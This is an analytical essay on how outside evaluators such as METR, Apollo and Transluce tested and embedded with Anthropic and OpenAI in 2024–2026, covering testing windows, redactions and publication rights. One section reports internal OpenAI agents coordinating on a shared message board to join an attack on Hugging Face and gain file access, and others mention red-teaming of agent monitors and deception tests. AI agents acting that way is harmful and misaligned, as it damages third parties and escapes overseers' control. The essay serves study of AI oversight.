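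METR said it was not checking whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. In the system card, Anthropic rated Opus 5.5 at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI R&D and said it was far from replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It also said external testing was "consistent with this determination", which can be true even though METR did not set out to verify the determination.

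METR's next summary shows how quickly such work can go out of date. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial improvement over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It recorded its observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November. By then it had published another assessment of Anthropic, based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for its broader view.

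### Approval by OpenAI, editing by Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic had different powers over what METR wrote:

| Model | What METR worked with | Testing time stated | Company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 38 hard tasks, an open-ended research task, a little information from Anthropic | None | None stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Final checkpoint, railfree version, raw reasoning traces, questionnaire answers | None | OpenAI had to approve it |
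| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Visible reasoning, a few tests, Anthropic's benchmark scores, questionnaire and interview | 10 business days | Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the result |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Five tasks | 10 business days | Same as for Mythos 5.1 |

OpenAI's terms were like those for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, and METR again said that the review had not led it to change its conclusions or tone.

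METR worked with Anthropic under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted each summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text published in Anthropic's system card. METR could therefore refuse to endorse a change it thought misleading.

A company can still influence a text without making it false. It might suggest a milder adjective or an extra reassuring sentence, and the evaluator might accept because neither seems worth a dispute. Readers of the Anthropic summaries know that METR agreed to every sentence, but not which sentences it would have written on its own. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said the review did not change its tone, but OpenAI had more power than Anthropic to stop publication.

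The lack of payment removes one reason for METR to please Anthropic, but METR still needs access to the next model.

### Harder tasks and harder scores

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents evidence from METR's tests of public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

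METR expanded its set of tasks for the update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and others are more open-ended. The article reports that some AI capabilities were still improving exponentially and that the length of tasks leading models could complete had doubled in four months.

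At that rate, the best models will be able to handle tasks four times as long in only eight months. Evaluators therefore have to keep building harder tasks, and long tasks are slow to build. Timing a person on a 100-hour task would take two and a half weeks of full-time work, which is longer than METR had with either of Anthropic's September models. METR has to do this work before the testing window opens. Extra days with one model would help only if suitable tasks were ready.

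METR also has limited staff. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, warns that limited capacity may cause METR to measure some models late or skip them.

Longer tasks solve only part of the problem, because much of AI research has no answer that a computer can check. Companies train models by rewarding correct results, which works well for coding and mathematics. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is harder, because its value may be unclear for months. A model could therefore become excellent at METR's checkable tasks while remaining a poor researcher.

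The November results support this concern. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests. He was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended work, but thought the field needed much more research to understand it.

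These weaknesses help explain how METR could judge that Mythos 5 was unlikely to automate R&D without being able to set an upper bound with software tasks. But such judgements are less exact than a time horizon, because experts may disagree about whether a proposed evaluation is useful. Reading and marking open-ended tasks also takes longer than running an automatic scorer, which gives METR a new reason to want more days for testing.

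By late 2026, short testing time still mattered but was no longer METR's main obstacle. When METR tested o1-preview in 2024, it saw many failures that it could probably have fixed with a few more days. With Mythos 5, it had too few hard tasks, and with GPT-5.6 Sol, it did not know how to count some successes.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had meant to keep some 1,200 agents separate, but they found a shared message board. In July 2026, about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face and gained access to files there, according to thezvi (2026) in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

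OpenAI let three outside investigators into its offices: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

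The team was trying to explain something that had already happened, rather than testing a model before release, so it needed records of what the agents had done, written and reasoned. METR had worked inside an AI company only once before, when one employee spent three weeks in March testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's own report to describe large gaps in the team's access. The investigators could not query the model involved, so they couldn't put it back in a similar situation, change one detail and see whether it behaved differently. Such an experiment would have been a good way to check an explanation of why the agents joined the attack.

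The investigators also could not directly access the relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure. Outsiders without this access have to rely on the company for some of the evidence and may be unable to tell whether it is complete. This matters more in an investigation than in an ordinary model test, because the company's own mistakes may be part of the explanation.

The three investigators also had far more material than they could read. The agents had produced more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. If the investigators had divided these equally and read for eight hours on each of their six days, they would have had about seven seconds per item. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

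Some findings are less vulnerable to an AI assistant's mistakes than others. Software can count how many agents posted on a message board without understanding what they wrote. Working out why an agent joined the attack requires interpreting its reasoning, and an AI assistant could misread many transcripts in the same way. The team could check a sample by hand, but a rare motive might not appear in it.

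With more days, the investigators could have read more of the records, but they would still have needed OpenAI's permission to query the model or examine the infrastructure data directly.

METR put the word "brief" in the report's title, where readers were less likely to miss it than the remark about limited time in METR's o3 report. Even so, thezvi treated the findings as accurate by default to avoid repeating "METR reports that" in a long commentary. This is reasonable, but it shows how easily an evaluator's caveats can get lost when someone else retells its findings.

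The inquiry was valuable despite its limits, because METR's account gave a much fuller picture than OpenAI's own technical report of how the agents had worked together and what they seemed to want. In thezvi's view, OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the most important questions unanswered. Greenblatt's main conclusion was that there are no good methods yet for understanding or overseeing what large groups of AI agents do and aim for.

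The incident also weakens the reassurance METR offered in June, when it cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal agents as a good sign. According to thezvi, the agents in the July attack had already mostly stopped by the time they lost their access. METR's June argument addressed only whether OpenAI would notice dangerous tendencies, but a company also needs to be able to stop an attack in time.

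Charnock and colleagues argue that outside investigators could respond faster if they had agreed on access in advance and already knew the company's systems. They also want evaluators to receive any information they request unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. After the inquiry, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies.

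## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. By December, both companies had signed agreements with evaluators, and the main dispute had shifted from testing time to how much the evaluators could publish.

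### The September pledges

Amodei urged the AI industry to slow down in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it, he committed Anthropic to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, such as METR (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models. He wanted every leading AI company to do this but said Anthropic would start alone.

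Evaluators who are always present don't depend on a testing window before each release. They can also examine a model while the company is still training it, as Apollo was arguing they should.

Amodei compared the plan to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges rejected the comparison, arguing that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it and that METR has too few staff for the job. Gyges is right about authority. A bank supervisor who finds a problem can act on it without telling the public, but METR can only persuade people, so the value of its work depends much more on what it is allowed to publish.

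Anthropic and OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant part as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge requires much less than employee-like access, and a company could arguably meet it with an ordinary testing contract.

### METR's terms

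METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. Under its central term, the company may remove non-public information from METR's report. In exchange, METR may tell readers that the company did so and whether any findings depend significantly on the missing material.

Suppose an evaluator sees ten measurements of how fast a company's models are improving. Six suggest 2.5 times the old rate and four suggest 1.5 times, so the average is 2.1. The company removes the six higher figures from the report as trade secrets. Readers who saw only the other four would conclude that the rate was 1.5 times the old one. Under METR's terms, the evaluator can still publish its estimate of 2.1 and explain that it relies on figures missing from the report. Readers then know that the visible figures are misleading, but they can't check whether the evaluator was right to weight all ten equally.

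The term also makes it harder for a company to use confidentiality as an excuse for removing embarrassing material, because METR can point out the omission. OpenAI's 2025 terms were much more restrictive, since OpenAI could legally have blocked some of METR's conclusions.

The day after METR published its approach, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic supplied their workspace and equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not veto the team's conclusions, while EconoTimes emphasised that it could still require some redactions. Both accounts are accurate, so Anthropic can limit the evidence that becomes public but cannot decide what METR concludes.

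Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic will probably need several evaluators. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, so a team of six is about a quarter of them, and METR also has work to do at OpenAI.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's first big report under these terms came out on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR started the work on 12 August, a month before the pledges, and finished on 29 October.

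Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. That comes to roughly 140 working days, compared with a combined 18 days on site at OpenAI for the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data.

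Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power and staffing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told METR when each model had become available to most employees. These dates let METR place models that Anthropic had never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

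METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores, as it had in September with Claude Mythos 5.1. This time it had more records and staff accounts to compare them with.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether the model has succeeded. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The estimate varies with the method:

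| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At twice its old speed, Anthropic makes in one year the progress that used to take two. At 1.3 times, it makes about 16 months' worth, and at 3 times, three years' worth.

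The confidence interval in the main analysis covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Most of the other methods fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look bigger than it was.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Their scores make it much harder to believe that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, which someone could still argue from the public models alone. METR could not have obtained this evidence by testing a single model before its release, no matter how much testing it did.

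METR was less sure why progress had sped up. It confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the speed has doubled, that guess implies that other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate.

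Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people now tried many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait weeks for a training run to finish.

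### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that would help rival companies move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

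According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This is a serious problem because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine them. The METR team was not unanimous even after seeing the evidence, so a reader who fully trusts METR's honesty could still wonder whether they would have agreed with the majority.

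According to Mowshowitz, the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that could stop research from speeding up further, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for anyone trying to predict what happens next, and outsiders can do little to check it. But Anthropic's reason for hiding the analysis is believable, because a rival would also like to know what limits the company's progress and how it gets around those limits.

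Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

METR corrected one misleading impression. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more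 informative than "less than two".

The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But an evaluator who had seen only the public version could not have known how close the figure was to 2, or how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

### A warning threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

The August document was Anthropic's Risk Report, in which the company argues that the risks from its models are low. METR published a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

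Both statements can be true, because an early warning should come before the danger is serious. The second still matters, because a company that decides too late that it has crossed a warning line loses some of the time the warning was meant to provide.

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz. Cotra wrote that, judging by METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This doesn't contradict METR's more cautious statement about July, because Cotra was describing the autumn, after several more months of progress.

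METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of the company's February Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was too weak to establish it. Anthropic had surveyed too few staff, asked questions that were not detailed enough, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research, and so create some of the same danger, long before it fully automated the work.

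Evidence outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6, persuaded METR that the risk was very low. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one.

The criticism in May was easy to follow because it concerned simple problems, such as a small sample or a miscounted answer. In November, METR had far better access and reached a more worrying conclusion, but readers could check less of its reasoning.

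Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing that conclusion, which is better evidence of METR's independence than OpenAI's approval of favourable reports in 2025. It is still limited evidence, because METR's estimate supported Anthropic's own argument for slowing down. Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

### OpenAI's four agreements

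On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and METR had tested OpenAI's models for years. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
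| Goodfire | The internals of models, to help monitor and correct training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests missed | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

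Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, might teach it to cheat or to hide what it is doing, so METR's assignment gives it the kind of access that Apollo called for in September. METR can sample checkpoints from a training run and read the company's records of misaligned behaviour. But it will study only one run, chosen in advance, so its work won't cover problems in other runs.

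Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to outside oversight. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the help but thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

The terms for Apollo Research and Transluce set out how OpenAI controls publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement. This right is similar to METR's term of 14 October.

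Apollo also may not publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. A formal confirmation also commits the company to a specific claim, as OpenAI's written answers about GPT-5 did. But employees are most useful to an investigator when they say things the company would not. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if it found the gap in the system's records or the company confirmed its own mistake. METR's report on Anthropic includes researchers' differing opinions about what had sped up their work. Under Apollo's rule,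 OpenAI would have had to confirm remarks like these before publication.

Transluce faces a different restriction. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish any results about such models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the other terms in unusual detail:

- Transluce takes no payment, while OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.
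- OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot. It will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.
- Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

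The ban on publishing results about internal models is a major limitation. Evaluators wanted to work inside AI companies partly because a model can do harm before its release. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an internal model, the committee will learn about it, but the public won't learn about it from Transluce's report. This is still much better than a confidential report to executives alone, because the committee is independent of OpenAI's management and could press the company to act. METR had more freedom at Anthropic, where it could publish an estimate that relied partly on unreleased models.

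### Altman's promise and OpenAI's account

Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators and given them valuable questions. But he argued that the agreements did not meet Altman's 12 September promise of employee-level access. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord, which he found plausible, but it did not mention Altman's promise. He feared that the company was retreating to the weaker Accord commitments, though he hoped the pilot would lead to the access Altman had promised.

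OpenAI says each evaluator gets what its assessment needs, including "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff. It also calls the agreements a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that has broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

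Mowshowitz is right about the present agreements. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Giving evaluators what they need for a set task also differs in principle from treating them like staff, because employees come across problems that nobody asked them to look for. An evaluator that must request each set of records can find only what it already suspects or what the company decides to show it.

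OpenAI has practical reasons to start small. It has to protect its models from theft, and neither it nor the evaluators have much experience of working this way. Whether OpenAI widens the access in 2027 will make it clearer if these reasons explain the limits.

Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which became public on 4 December, was a discouraging early sign. According to EconoTimes, the restrictions could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. OpenAI had asked Apollo to answer nearly the same two questions. But the complaint came early in a four-month project, when OpenAI could still restore the access.

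### Transparent evidence and trade secrets

The evaluators' complaints shifted from short testing time to limits on publication, partly because they had more time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and Apollo expects to spend four months at OpenAI. But with deeper access, more of the evidence is likely to be secret. An evaluator who sends prompts to a model from outside can publish the prompts and answers, and anyone can repeat the test after the model's release. If the evaluator instead reads training records, its conclusions depend on material that nobody outside the company has.

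Six weeks before METR's report on Anthropic, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. An auditor needs a clear claim and an agreed way to check it, but researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra therefore wants outside evaluators to behave more like scientists, who propose explanations, look for evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

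Cotra gives three reasons for publication. First, companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Those documents now rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method and see whether it works. Second, publication brings in scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a catastrophe but would gain much less from speed. Third, it lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell a careful investigation from a friendly one, and a company could pick whichever evaluator asked the fewest questions.

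Cotra accepts that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. METR's report on Anthropic required readers to trust METR's judgement, since METR's own staff disagreed after seeing the hidden evidence. Cotra also accepts that perfect transparency is impossible, because evaluators have limited time and companies have intellectual property to protect. In the Hugging Face inquiry, for example, METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

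The companies' case for withholding details is that, if rivals learn from public documents, a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help them speed up too. That would hurt Anthropic's business and worsen the race that Amodei wants to slow. Anthropic adds that some information could help malicious people. It argues that it can be accountable without releasing such details by letting evaluators see everything relevant and publish reasoned conclusions.

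The strength of this argument depends on the kind of evidence. Details of a monitoring system's failures might help an attacker, but they would also help other companies build better monitors. Most of the benefits Cotra describes come from evidence like this, and a company should need a specific reason to withhold it. A rival could, however, use training methods and plans for using computing power to build more powerful models without becoming any safer. METR's assessment of Anthropic was about the speed of research, so it involved an unusual amount of this second kind of evidence. Apollo's and Transluce's work on deception should involve less, which will make heavy redactions in their reports harder to justify.

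Confidentiality also serves a company's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot judge why a company redacted a passage they cannot see. Others could judge on their behalf. Transluce's full findings, for instance, will go to a board committee, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A second evaluator could also examine the same records and make its own estimate without publishing secrets. If it also found about twice the old speed, readers would have less reason to worry that the figure depended on METR's judgement.

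## What speaking up cost the evaluators

Companies have mostly invited back the evaluators who complained. The table lists the main public statements about short tests, limited access or results the evaluator did not fully trust, and what the same company offered the evaluator next.

| Date | Evaluator | Model or subject | Testing window | What the evaluator said | Next known access from the same company |
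|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | METR | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 15 calendar days, across three versions | Could not confidently set an upper bound | An earlier checkpoint of o1, before its release |
| Late 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | "Limited"; length not stated | A longer test could support firmer conclusions | Versions from several stages of development, by September 2025 |
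| Dec 2024 | METR | o1 (OpenAI) | Not stated | Result was not a good upper bound | GPT-4.5, for seven days |
| Apr 2025 | METR | o3 (OpenAI) | 15 days | Had a "relatively short time" | GPT-5, for three weeks |
| May 2025 | Apollo | Early Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Not stated | Advised against releasing this version | Later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Nov 2025 | METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | Two weeks | Learned of a possible bug late; did not verify OpenAI's assurances | Internal models, for the Frontier Risk Report |
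| Feb 2026 | Apollo | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | At most 10 working days before release | Gave no formal assessment; better experiments needed much more time | Not known |
| Feb 2026 | UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Three working days | Tried a limited number of scenarios | Later major models, but not Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| June 2026 | METR | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Not stated | Needed more time, evaluations and information | Eleven weeks at Anthropic; 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 |
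| June 2026 | METR | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Not stated | Had no reliable score | Six days in OpenAI's offices |
| Aug 2026 | METR and Redwood | Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | Six days | Called the inquiry brief; described gaps in access | Three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring; another assessment agreed in November |
| Nov 2026 | METR | Speed of Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | Too early to know |
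| Dec 2026 | Apollo | OpenAI's models and safeguards | Four months planned | OpenAI had narrowed the work | Too early to know |

In ten of these thirteen cases, the company gave the evaluator access again. It isn't clear whether Anthropic has given Apollo another model since Apollo declined to judge Claude Opus 4.6, and the last two statements are too recent to have had consequences. The access after the Hugging Face inquiry was especially generous. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses.

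A company could also punish an evaluator by giving it less time for its next test, but the length of METR's tests of OpenAI's models doesn't seem to follow the tone of METR's last statement. METR's time did fall sharply once, from about two weeks for o1-preview to seven days for GPT-4.5, just after it published two criticisms in January 2025, of tests done shortly before release and of its own results for o1. But OpenAI then gave it 15 days for o3, and three weeks for GPT-5 after METR had complained about o3. METR warmly praised the GPT-5 arrangements, then got only two weeks for the next model.

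### Possible counterexamples

The clearest known case of exclusion is from September 2026, when UK AISI was left out of testing Claude Mythos 5.1. This was reportedly the first time the institute had been excluded from a major model, which suggests that Anthropic kept giving it major models for months after it disclosed its three-day test in February. A punishment for the disclosure would probably have come sooner, though there may have been a dispute that outsiders don't know about.

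OpenAI seems to have kept working with UK AISI after an awkward result. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not verify whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. Some months later, OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release.

METR's relationship with Anthropic in 2025 is harder to interpret. That year METR tested GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for OpenAI, but it lists only one piece of work with Anthropic, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The review appeared on 28 October and concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already on sale. METR had published its note on the limits of its tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January, so one could suspect that Anthropic had taken offence.

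The evidence for this is weak. METR's list is incomplete, because it also omits the tests of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Mythos 5, which did take place. The January note was about OpenAI's model as much as Anthropic's, and OpenAI gave METR another model within weeks. Anthropic may have preferred other testers that year, or METR may have been short of staff. If there was a rift, it didn't last. By March 2026, Anthropic had shown METR an unredacted version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) and had let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking its monitoring.

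Google, Meta and xAI are missing from the table for a different reason. Google and Meta took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, and METR names Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its past partners, but not xAI. METR's list of updates includes no pre-release test of a model from any of the three companies, although CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind and xAI. Evaluators can't complain about short testing time on a model they never receive, so a simple count of complaints makes OpenAI and Anthropic look worse than companies that let in fewer outsiders.

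### Why renewed access is weak evidence

All ten known outcomes were returns, but ten is a small sample. If each statement had the same independent chance of ending the relationship, ten returns would rule out only chances above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

The ten cases aren't independent either. Six involve METR and OpenAI, which may have learned to tolerate each other's behaviour after their first disagreement. Counting each relationship once leaves four cases: METR with OpenAI, METR with Anthropic, Apollo with Anthropic, and the government institutes with Anthropic. The evaluators returned in all four, but so few cases can only rule out a chance of not returning above about 53%.

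Most of the statements were also mild. "Relatively short time" is hardly an accusation, and METR's remarks about upper bounds were technical caveats that companies published in their own system cards. Both a company that never punishes criticism and one that punishes only harsh criticism would invite METR back after such remarks, so the renewed access does little to show which kind of company OpenAI or Anthropic is.

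Companies also gain credibility from outside tests, as Anthropic did from UK AISI's. A tester that publishes a few caveats may look more independent, which makes its name more useful to the company. A company could therefore invite a tester back for this benefit rather than because it is willing to hear bad news.

Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published the advice and continued to work with Apollo. This is the best evidence that an evaluator can be blunt and keep working with a developer. But Anthropic had found much the same problem itself and released a later version anyway, so the advice did Anthropic little harm.

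METR's disagreement with Anthropic in November 2026 is a harder test of whether evaluators can speak up safely. METR thought the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, which challenges Anthropic's judgement of its own safety policy. Apollo's complaint about OpenAI in December may be an even harder test, because it concerned an agreement that was still in effect. If both evaluators keep or improve their access in 2027, the case that speaking up is safe will be much stronger.

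Some losses of access would never become public. METR (2026) explained in February that its confidentiality policy has six levels of secrecy and covers its relationships with AI companies as well as their models and data. An evaluator with a policy like this might lose an invitation and be unable to say so. Companies could also leave METR's Frontier Risk Report without any public notice. Four stayed to the end, but readers would not know if a fifth had withdrawn because it disliked METR's draft findings.

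Researchers who never had a formal relationship are even harder to count, because those who stay away because of the risks leave no statement to put in a table. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work warning that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. That work led to calls for a "safe harbour", which would protect researchers who test models in good faith.

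### What evaluators pay for access

Even an evaluator that keeps its access may lose some control over its text. OpenAI's right to approve METR's reports and Anthropic's redactions are obvious examples, but readers can easily miss smaller losses. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It admitted that companies had also removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and the report did not note those redactions. The details might have persuaded a sceptical reader, even if METR could reach the same conclusions without them.

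Secrecy can also keep information from an evaluator's own staff. METR's tester wrote a 26-page report after the March 2026 exercise at Anthropic. Anthropic received the full report, but only some METR staff received even a redacted version, according to METR (2026). Restricting access is sensible for a document about security weaknesses, since each extra reader could leak it, but it meant that colleagues who would normally check the work couldn't see all of it. METR later published more detailed findings in the Frontier Risk Report.

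METR, a small nonprofit, has to protect the secrets that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic share with it, because attackers may want them. It disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information.

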